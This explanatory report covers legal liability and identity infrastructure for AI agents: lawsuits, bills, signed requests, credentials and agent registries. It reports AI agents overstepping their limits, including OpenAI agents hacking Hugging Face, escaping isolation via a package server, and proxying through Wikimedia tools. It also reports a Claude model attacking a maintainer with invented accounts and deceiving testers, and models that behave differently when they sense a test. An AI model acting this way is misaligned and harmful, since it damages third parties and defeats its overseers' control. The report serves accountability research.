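Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had destroyed data belonging to the project's users. Those users would have a plausible case against the institute, which chose the test and ran it with an open path to the internet. Because the institute is part of the government, they would sue the Crown, whose liability depends largely on wrongs by its human servants and agents. They would therefore have to identify careless decisions by the institute's staff, and could not simply attribute the model's conduct to the government.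 A prosecution under Britain's Computer Misuse Act would face the obstacle of proving that a person knew the act was unauthorised.

A claim against Anthropic would be less certain. The claimants would say that it supplied a model with a dangerous tendency, and could cite Anthropic's own assessment, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could reply that an expert operator had chosen to test hacking with safeguards off, and that the company had no control over the institute's network. If the case came before a Californian court, AB 316 would apply to both organisations, since Anthropic developed the AI and the institute used it. The law would prevent them from blaming the model in their defence, although each could still argue that the other was at fault.

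The institute's follow-up work could matter more in the next case than in this one. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. An operator who reads this can hardly argue that a warning in the instructions was a sufficient precaution. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so a good test result may be weak evidence that an operator took reasonable care.

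### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the first official to take OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face incident. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the state sued in San Francisco Superior Court under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Under this law, the state can challenge a business practice as unfair without proving, as hacking law would require, that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into a computer.

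California accuses OpenAI of failing to stop its agents and of deceiving the public about the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The suit also accuses the company of endangering state and private computer systems, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

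OpenAI responded publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as quoted in Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). The company also said it was working on a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, but it is an awkward argument for a defendant, because a risk that the whole industry knows about is foreseeable.

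The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but it can compel OpenAI to answer, which the outside researchers who examined the agents' records could not do.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had already filed a private suit against OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in the same court in late September. It argues that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing such access. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents did the hacking themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, says the suit mainly seeks a court order against further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

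LASST's case could become an early test of AB 316, but it faces other legal obstacles first. Section 502 gives the owner or lessee of the affected computer a right to sue. LASST is neither, so OpenAI will probably challenge its right to bring the case. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted knowingly. If the suit is dismissed on either ground, the court may say little about autonomous agents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has reportedly been investigating OpenAI and other developers. Duball cites reports from the end of September that the inquiry was likely to escalate, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Ohm has suggested that the FTC's powers are a workable way to hold developers to account because they do not depend on criminal intent. However, an investigation can end without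 charges, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

### Washington's competing plans

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. But Bessent's principle is broader than existing law, which usually holds creators liable only if a claimant can prove carelessness, a defect or intent.

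On 9 October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force did not specify the consequences of ignoring the warning (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). In September, AI executives had also signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but a victim cannot sue on a moral commitment.

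Two proposals in Congress would change the law. One, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA to create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the bill, an operator's liability would depend on whether it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

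"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it would remove much of the problem of proving developers' intent. In the Hugging Face incident, there would be little dispute about what OpenAI knew, because it was measuring its agents' hacking ability at the time. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. In the AI Security Institute's test, the standard would expose Anthropic more than the institute, even though the institute controlled the test. It is also a low threshold for a crime that Murphy has suggested could send executives to prison.

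The bill has not become law, and reports from the start of October disagree about whether it had been introduced. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so.

The other proposal is at an even earlier stage. On 7 October, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, for comment before formal introduction. Stanciuc reports that the act would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Under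 the act, a maintainer like the one in the institute's test who suffered real damage could claim from Anthropic without examining how it had trained the model.

### Is existing law enough?

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements to tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than a general overhaul. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his case. He rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and thinks its distinctive liability problems arise only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. Problems in proving causation resemble those in medical malpractice, where patients must also explain an outcome they could not observe and may not understand. He proposes that courts treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make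 the producer liable without proof of carelessness.

Legal history partly supports this view. Courts adapted negligence law to railways and mass-produced goods, and Ohm told the Senate that the common law's "genius" is its flexibility. Moffatt is a modest example, since the tribunal needed no new doctrine to reject Air Canada's excuse. But Herbosch's proposal on training data would not cover every failure. OpenAI deliberately trained its research model to be highly persistent, which a lawyer would call a design choice, and that persistence contributed to the attack. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

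Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a larger gap. According to Stanciuc, he told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be liable under current law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His warning is most convincing where an agent harms a stranger and nobody can be proved careless. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs. California's suit may also show that ordinary business law covers more than he expects.

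The largest gap in liability concerns developers whose models other companies run, according to Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026). Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls developers "shadow principals" because they shape an agent's behaviour without being its principal, the person on whose behalf it legally acts. For instance, a developer can use instructions the customer never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing duties on the developer in such a case. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers widen the gap by using contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the model.

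One argument for leaving most of the liability with the operator is that the operator decides what an agent may do and can keep a dangerous one off the internet, while a developer may have thousands of customers whose plans it does not know. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US bill, focuses instead on developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it makes deployers liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Neither approach fits every case. The operator in the institute's test was better placed to prevent harm because it controlled the network, but a small business that buys a finished agent may have no way of discovering a hidden tendency to attack strangers.

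Strict liability would avoid many of these arguments about fault, and lawyers have long accepted it for some dangers. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English landowner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable, while pet owners are usually liable only if they were at fault or knew the animal was dangerous. Solicitors Journal compares a predictable AI tool to the pet and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions to the wild animal. Critics object that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike and could discourage useful agents. The first objection is only partly right, because a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for.

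How much strict liability would help victims depends on which harms it covers. Ohm would apply it to serious injury or death from AI-related cyberattacks, and the Future of Life Institute to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Neither version would have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were stolen credentials, copied code and weeks of repairs. Victims of that more ordinary kind of damage would still have to find out whose agent caused it, then prove fault or find a statute that covers them.

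## How can a website tell whose agent it is dealing with?

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has had to work out whose AI agents were using its sites. Its staff searched for agents after reading reports that agents had misused other services (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). The foundation published its findings on 5 October 2026 and believes that OpenAI operated the agents it found.

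Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the community approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas that general readers do not see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it as a proxy to fetch data from other websites through Wikimedia's servers. Some agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, in the same way. A site that gets a request through a proxy receives only the proxy's address, so if these attempts had worked, the sites the agents contacted would have traced them to Wikimedia.

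The agents also sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public search tool for Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

### What the attribution rested on

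Wikimedia combined its own investigation with research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation also published a list of the edits.

Researchers found roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on a German site called DSEWiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Some of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Neither clue would prove much alone, because anyone can choose an account name and many companies rent computers from Azure. But the researchers also found related traffic from a tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. Together, these clues made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed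 it. Investigators then found similar messages on other sites, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

OpenAI has been more guarded about Wikimedia. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a spokesman said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was analysing the activity with the foundation. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that a week after the announcement OpenAI had still not confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI also said it had so far found nothing to confirm a link with the outage, according to РИА Новости's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026).

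The outage shows how little a website can tell from requests about who sent them. It lasted almost four days, from 7 to 11 May, and at its peak half of all outside queries timed out. Wikimedia's engineers set their first traffic limits after examining one in every 128 requests, a sample that missed one of the programs causing the overload. They found that program only on the last day, when someone read the logs by hand. In its review of the outage, Wikimedia blames "aggressive web scrapers" (programs that copy web pages in bulk) and does not name OpenAI, according to Novaknown. The agents may therefore have contributed to the outage, but nobody has established that they did.

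Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, expressed concern about how hard it had been to investigate the agents' behaviour and trace it to a source, according to Muncaster. Wikimedia has not said how much that work cost, but OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its own review of 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, as Bot Mutiny reports. A charity that relies on donations cannot match that spending. The foundation demands, at a minimum, that AI systems operate in a way that non-profit website owners "can easily identify", as quoted by Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

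### Names and addresses

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is through the User-Agent, a short label that a web request can include to name the software that sent it. OpenAI uses several of these labels. According to Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, ChatGPT-User fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT for fresh information, while OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for search. A site owner can use the labels to admit one kind of visitor and block another.

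The label is reliable only when the visitor is honest, because the visitor writes it and can write anything. A scraper can copy the label of an ordinary browser or a well-known search engine.

A site can also compare the network address a request came from with the addresses that some AI companies publish for their bots. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the server sends its reply there and a visitor who gave a false address would never receive it. But an address only identifies a machine or a network, and the machine often belongs to a cloud company with many customers. The cloud company may know which customer was using it, but will rarely tell a stranger without a court order. Proxies hide the original address, and an agent running on somebody's laptop has the same address as that person's own browsing.

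Site owners can also plant canary tokens, which are unique pieces of text that they will recognise if the text turns up elsewhere. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scrapers, the programs that collect web data for AI chatbots. If a site shows each scraper different text and a chatbot later repeats one version, the owner can infer which scraper supplied it. The method could expose a company that copies pages under a false name. It would not help with an agent that edits a page and leaves, since the text may never reappear.

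### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures are much harder to fake. The operator creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message:

s = Sign(private key, message)

The website then runs a matching test, Verify(public key, message, s). The test succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message, so it fails if even one character changes on the way.

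HTTP Message Signatures is a standard for signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2024 as RFC 9421. The sender chooses which parts of the request to sign and can add the time of signing, an expiry time and a single-use random number. If the signature covers the name of the receiving site, a dishonest shop cannot forward the request to a second shop and pose as the agent. The expiry time and the random number make it harder to record a request and resend it later.

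Web Bot Auth is a proposal to apply this standard to automated visitors. Each signed request points to a web domain where the operator publishes its public keys in a fixed location. The website fetches the key and checks that the request was signed with that operator's key. Because the website recognises the operator by its domain rather than its network addresses, the operator can move its agents to another cloud company and keep the same identity.

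OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only product in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests, so OpenAI knew how to make an agent identifiable to websites. A similar signature on the traffic to Wikimedia would have spared the foundation most of its investigation.

A valid signature identifies only a domain, and anyone can register a domain with a meaningless name for a few dollars. Somebody still has to connect the domain to a company or person, which is one reason people have proposed public registries of agents. A signature is also no evidence of good behaviour, because a malicious operator can sign every request it sends.

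### Who authorised the agent, and for what?

Suppose a shop receives a signed order for shoes from a shopping assistant. The shop knows which firm runs the assistant, but not whether any customer asked for the shoes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a customer authorised the agent, using three signed documents called tokens. The first, an ID token from a login service, establishes who the user is. The second describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long.

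South and colleagues' design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". This is practical because many websites already use them. They also suggest translating a user's plain-language instructions into rules that a computer can enforce, though some of the meaning will be lost. A shop's software can check a price limit or an expiry date, but it cannot easily check whether a pair of shoes is "good for my first marathon".

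Sometimes a website or operator also needs to know which copy of an agent did something. Only a fraction of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents' credentials had named only OpenAI, Hugging Face would have known whom to call, but OpenAI could not have used them to work out which agents to stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, meaning single running copies of a system, such as one conversation with a chatbot. The identifier could come with information about the underlying system and any incidents involving the instance. A website could then block one misbehaving instance and continue to serve the operator's other customers.

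An instance identifier is of little use by itself, because an operator can delete an instance with a bad record and start a new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also discusses "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. This link matters more for accountability than the identifier does, because it leads to someone who can be held liable.

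### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer wants a shopping assistant to buy running shoes. Details vary between proposals, but the process could go like this:

1. **Issue.** On Monday the customer tells the assistant to buy one pair for no more than €120 by Friday evening. She approves these terms on her phone, and her bank, which has already checked who she is, issues a signed credential containing them. The credential also includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the credential cannot use it without the matching private key.
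2. **Signing.** The agent finds a pair for €95. It sends the order and the credential to the shop, with a signature that covers the shop's web address, the contents of the order and the time.
3. **Checking.** The shop verifies the agent's signature and then the bank's. It confirms that the key in the credential is the one that signed the order, that the credential has not expired, and that €95 is within the limit. Finally, it checks that the customer has not cancelled the credential.
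4. **Revocation.** If she had changed her mind on Tuesday, she could have cancelled in her bank's app. The bank cannot retrieve every copy of a credential, so it publishes a list of cancelled ones for shops to consult.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has a compact format for such lists, called Bitstring Status List. Each credential has a numbered position in a long string of zeros and ones, and the bank cancels a credential by changing its digit from 0 to 1. A list has room for at least 131,072 credentials. The shop downloads the whole list, so the bank doesn't learn which customer the shop is dealing with.

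A shop that updates its copy of the revocation list every hour could accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. Revocation also doesn't undo an order that has already gone through, so the customer still needs the ordinary right to cancel or return goods.

The agent could also present the same credential to two shops and buy two pairs. Each shop would see a valid order below €120, so only the bank, or whoever else handles the payments, could notice the second purchase. And if the agent buys the wrong size, every check will still pass. The credential shows that the customer allowed a purchase on certain terms, but judging whether the agent did its job well requires a record of what it was told and what it did.

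### The state of the standards

Some parts of this process, such as OAuth and HTTP Message Signatures, are finished standards. The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025, and large internet companies, including Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon, began to support it while it was still a draft. Payment companies have also moved quickly, probably because they already lose money to fraud. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to record what a customer authorised.

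In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents and invited comments until 2 April. The paper asks how an organisation should identify its agents, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to keep the agent linked to the human it acts for. It names OAuth and OpenID Connect among the standards that a demonstration project could use.

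NIST's paper focuses on agents that organisations use in their own work. This is a sensible place to start, because an employer can require every agent on its network to have a credential, whereas Wikimedia cannot require this of its visitors. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, made a similar distinction in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It considers existing methods adequate for agents that stay within one organisation's systems, but sees unsolved problems when agents move between organisations or pass their authority to other agents.

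### Agents without credentials

Credentials identify only agents whose operators want them identified. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for the agents that attacked Hugging Face to visit other companies' sites, so the company had little reason to give them credentials. A criminal who runs an open-weight model has even less reason to do so.

Websites can treat unsigned visitors with more caution. A site might let anyone read its pages at a modest speed but require a credential for bulk queries or for changing anything. Honest operators would then have a reason to sign, and the remaining anonymous traffic could do less damage. But such restrictions also affect harmless visitors who have no credential. In January 2026, Wikimedia's engineers hurriedly blocked unlabelled traffic because the Wikidata Query Service was completely down, and they shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour,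 according to Novaknown. A strict rule could also make small developers dependent on whichever large companies decide whose signatures to trust.

Operators could also sign traffic where it leaves their network, so that an agent's requests identify the operator even if the agent does not cooperate. This is promising for laboratories that test dangerous systems, but it works only if all traffic leaves through a point where it is signed. A signing system that did not cover OpenAI's package server would have missed the agents that escaped through it.

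### Stolen credentials

OpenAI's agents used strangers' access tokens on Hugging Face. These were bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so Hugging Face's systems identified an agent using one as the token's owner. A weak credential can therefore be worse than none, because it directs suspicion at an innocent person.

The shopping credential above avoids this by requiring proof that the sender holds a private key. An OAuth extension called DPoP serves the same purpose. Operators can also keep private keys in hardware that signs messages but never releases the keys. Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

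Signatures don't help if an attacker takes control of the agent rather than its key. For example, a prompt injection on a web page may cause an agent to buy gift cards for a stranger. The agent then signs the order with its real key, so the signature is valid. The main protection is to set tight limits on what the agent may buy. Asking the customer to confirm anything unusual also helps, but frequent requests make the agent less useful.

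### Agents that start other agents

An agent may divide a job among sub-agents. If it shares its own credential with all of them, the shop cannot tell them apart, and a sub-agent that only needs to compare prices can also spend €120.

OAuth's token exchange standard (RFC 8693) can record a chain of delegation, such as a price-comparison agent acting for a shopping agent, which is acting for a customer. But under the standard, the website bases its decision only on the customer and the agent making the request. Any agents in between are recorded for information only.

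Another approach lets each agent limit the authority it passes on, but not expand it. Macaroons, a type of credential that Birgisson and colleagues at Google described in 2014, work this way. Any holder can add a restriction, such as "read prices only" or "expires in ten minutes", and the cryptography prevents later holders from removing it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose similar tokens for AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026).

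Restrictions of this kind still don't limit what several sub-agents spend in total. A shopping agent could give three sub-agents a limit of €120 each, and together they could spend €360 without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the agent would have to divide the budget in advance, or a central service would have to track the spending. Cancelling the original credential must also disable every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents at other companies.

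### What happens to anonymity?

People can read most of the web without giving their names. If every agent had to reveal who authorised it, someone who used one to research a disease or find a divorce lawyer would reveal their identity to dozens of sites. Websites that cannot reliably distinguish agents from people may also start asking everybody for credentials, including people who do not use agents.

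Operators have reasons to value anonymity too. Gizmodo reported that when Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent and tried to find out who was running it, its operator, Jacobs, objected to their efforts and called the ban an "overreaction". His complaint is weaker than a reader's would be, because he had set a program to work on pages that other people maintain, and they had good reason to want to know whom to contact about it.

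In many cases a website needs only the operator's name. Wikimedia had to find out whether OpenAI was responsible, and the names of individual OpenAI employees would have added little. A shopping firm could sign its agents' requests and keep its customers' names private unless a court ordered it to disclose them. Websites would not learn who the customers were, but the firm would still hold a detailed record of what they did. A hobbyist is both operator and user, so naming the operator would also identify the user.

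Anonymous credentials, a cryptographic method, are a more private alternative. A trusted issuer checks a person once, and the person can later prove to a website that they passed without revealing who they are. Neither the website nor the issuer can connect one visit with another. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed using such credentials to limit how many requests each agent can make. The credentials could have helped Wikimedia control its traffic in May without blocking harmless users, as long as the heavy users could not get large numbers of them.

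But if nobody can connect a visit to a person, nobody can find that person after an agent does damage. The issuer of an anonymous credential could keep a way to identify its holder under a court order, although hackers and governments would then have a reason to target the issuer. A sensible compromise is for sites to require more identification as the possible harm grows. Reading a public page at an ordinary speed should require none, and heavy use could require an anonymous credential. An agent that edits, buys or runs code on someone else's system can do harm that someone may have to pay for, so the site should be able to find out who operates it.

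## What would a registry of agents achieve?

A registry would let a website find out who is responsible for an agent. The agent's signature identifies only a web domain, but the website could look up the agent's identifier in the registry and find the name of the responsible person or company, their contact details and the agent's stated purpose.

If the programs that overloaded Wikimedia's query service in May had carried registered identifiers, the engineers could have looked up the operators and phoned them instead of spending days studying samples of traffic. The purposes stated in the registry would also have helped with the wiki edits, because an agent registered to fetch research data has no obvious reason to change a citation tool.

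Courts also need to identify an agent before they can apply any rule about who pays for its mistakes. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls identification the "bottleneck", because every position in the debate over liability depends on it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats agent registration as part of the infrastructure governments need to make and apply rules about AI.

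Companies, cars and ships are already registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that registering a car gives an accident victim an identified person or company to pursue, even though it does not prevent accidents.

Registry entries need not be public. AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI, describes a registry run by a third party that would record what each agent is authorized to do and which person or company is behind it. A shop selling socks might ignore the registry or check only that the agent has an entry. A bank that receives an order to transfer a large sum could ask who is behind the agent.

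Developers could publish this information without a registry, but they tend to disclose little voluntarily. Most developers of the thirty products in the AI Agent Index shared little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society, according to *Governance & Regulation*, an online guide to the rules for agents. A registry could at least require a few facts, starting with a name and a contact.

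### The EU database

The European Union's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Developers must register themselves and their system before they put it on the market or into service. This applies to systems for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers must register an Annex III system even if they judge it to be low-risk.

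An agent that ranks job applications therefore belongs in the database, but a shopping assistant or a coding agent that submits changes to strangers' software does not. Blycha and colleagues think that Annex III probably leaves out most agents. It would have left out the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because hacking tests are not among the listed purposes.

The database also identifies the developer more reliably than the operator. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also register, but most private operators don't have to. Someone whose server an agent has damaged usually needs to find the operator first.

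### Two bills in Congress

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create what Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls a registry for trusted AI agents at the FTC. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI said it was the source of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The bill is mainly about competition. Customers of online platforms with more than 50 million American users would have the right to send an agent of their choice, and the platform would have to admit it on the same terms as the customer. But whoever offers or operates the agent would first have to register with the FTC. Under the June draft, the requirement would cover even people who run an agent only for themselves.

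The draft also sets out fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client. An agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and must not benefit itself at the user's expense. It must keep records that the user can see, and it may not use the user's data for advertising. Users cannot waive these protections. A shopping assistant that secretly favoured shops paying its developer a commission would probably break the rules. The draft places the duties on the agent, which cannot legally bear them, but it also requires the provider to take reasonable measures and holds the provider responsible for any pattern of violations.

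These duties protect the agent's user and do little for anyone else. A platform may turn away an agent that repeatedly helps with fraud or malicious activity, but the draft bill provides no compensation for the victims. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not even allocate losses between the parties to a purchase when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

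The other bill is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in September. It would have the standards institute NIST write guidance on how an organisation can find every agent on its own systems and keep a continuous inventory of those agents. The organisation should also verify who built and who operates each agent, using more than "a vendor's word" (Congressman Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). NIST would have a year to write them. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

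A company's internal inventory of its own agents is different from a public registry. An inventory might have helped OpenAI notice that agents were gathering on a package server they had no legitimate reason to use. Hugging Face could have used one to determine that the intruder was not one of its own agents, but not to find out which company's agent it was.

### Treating an agent like a company

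Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, takes company law as a model. When a state registers a company, it creates something with a legal status that did not exist before. Werbach wants the registration of an agent to have a similar effect, although the result would be a "legal-governance object" rather than a person. Operators could choose among three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
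- Standard registration adds its function, the operator responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the operator gets legal protection, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and computers can read.

Limited liability caps what an operator can lose, so it gives operators a reason to register voluntarily. Werbach borrows a safeguard from company law called piercing the veil, in which a court removes the cap and makes the owners pay. An operator who registered an agent for shopping and used it to manipulate share prices would be an obvious candidate for losing the cap.

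Estonia's government is developing a state-backed system that would register agents through the people responsible for them. Work began in June 2026, according to *Before we power businesses with AI agents* by Vahtras, who runs e-Residency, the Estonian programme that gives foreigners a digital identity for doing business there. Under the current proposal, a person would receive a numeric identifier and could link one or more agents to it. The person would be liable for what those agents do, and each agent could act only within the permissions it had received. For example, an agent might be allowed to prepare payments but not approve them. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* says people should not have to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

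This fits a country where accountants already file taxes for their clients through the state's digital systems. It is harder to apply to large companies, because it would be unfair to make an employee who registers an agent for the company pay personally for the agent's mistakes.

Blycha and colleagues go furthest with their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, which would check an agent's behaviour against its registry entry while the agent runs. Most registries only record what an agent is supposed to do and leave others to discover whether it does something else.

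Registration begins when someone creates an agent, with a record of who that person is and what authority they gave the agent. The responsible person then signs digital instruments that set the agent's limits in a form software can apply. Before each significant act, a checkpoint outside the agent compares the act with those limits and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. If a shopping assistant with a limit of €120 tried to spend €300, its operator's checkpoint would stop the order. The shop would have its own checkpoint, so it would not have to rely on the operator's. Cancelling the registration would end the agent's authority wherever participants use the system.

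The obvious weakness is that an agent could bypass the checkpoint, as OpenAI's agents bypassed their isolation through the package server. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design would not stop an agent from breaking into a machine, and they list a formal threat model and empirical validation among their open questions.

The proposed register would also be "name-blind", meaning it would not display the names of the people behind agents. This would protect hobbyists, but a victim would presumably have to ask the registrar or a court for the name.

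ERC-8004 is a technical standard for registries that no state runs. It uses a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain. According to *Registering the Machine*, one register gives each agent an identifier that it can use anywhere, a second records feedback from those who have dealt with it, and a third allows independent checks of its behaviour. The standard is meant for agents from different organisations that deal with one another without existing trust.

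ERC-8004 shows that registering agents is technically feasible, but it does less for accountability. The owner of an entry may be visible only as a blockchain address, and no court can serve a lawsuit on an address alone. Feedback is also easy to fake, because an agent that can invent accounts to pressure a software maintainer, as Claude Mythos 5 did, can use them to give itself good feedback.

The designs differ most in whom they oblige to register and in what happens to agents that are missing from the list:

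| Design | What an entry contains | Who must register | Who checks | Effect of a missing or false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | The system and its developer | Developers of Annex III systems | Mostly the developer, subject to investigation by authorities | The developer breaks the AI Act and risks a fine |
| AI AGENT Act | The provider, on terms the FTC sets | Anyone whose agent uses a large platform's agent interface | The FTC or a private certifier | The platform may refuse access, and the FTC can remove the provider and seek penalties |
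| Stop Rogue AI Act | Each agent on an organisation's systems, with its builder and operator | Federal agencies and contractors, with others free to join in | The organisation itself | The organisation can block the agent |
| Werbach | An identifier, with more detail at higher levels | Nobody | Insurers, courts and trading partners | The operator gets no legal protection or may lose it |
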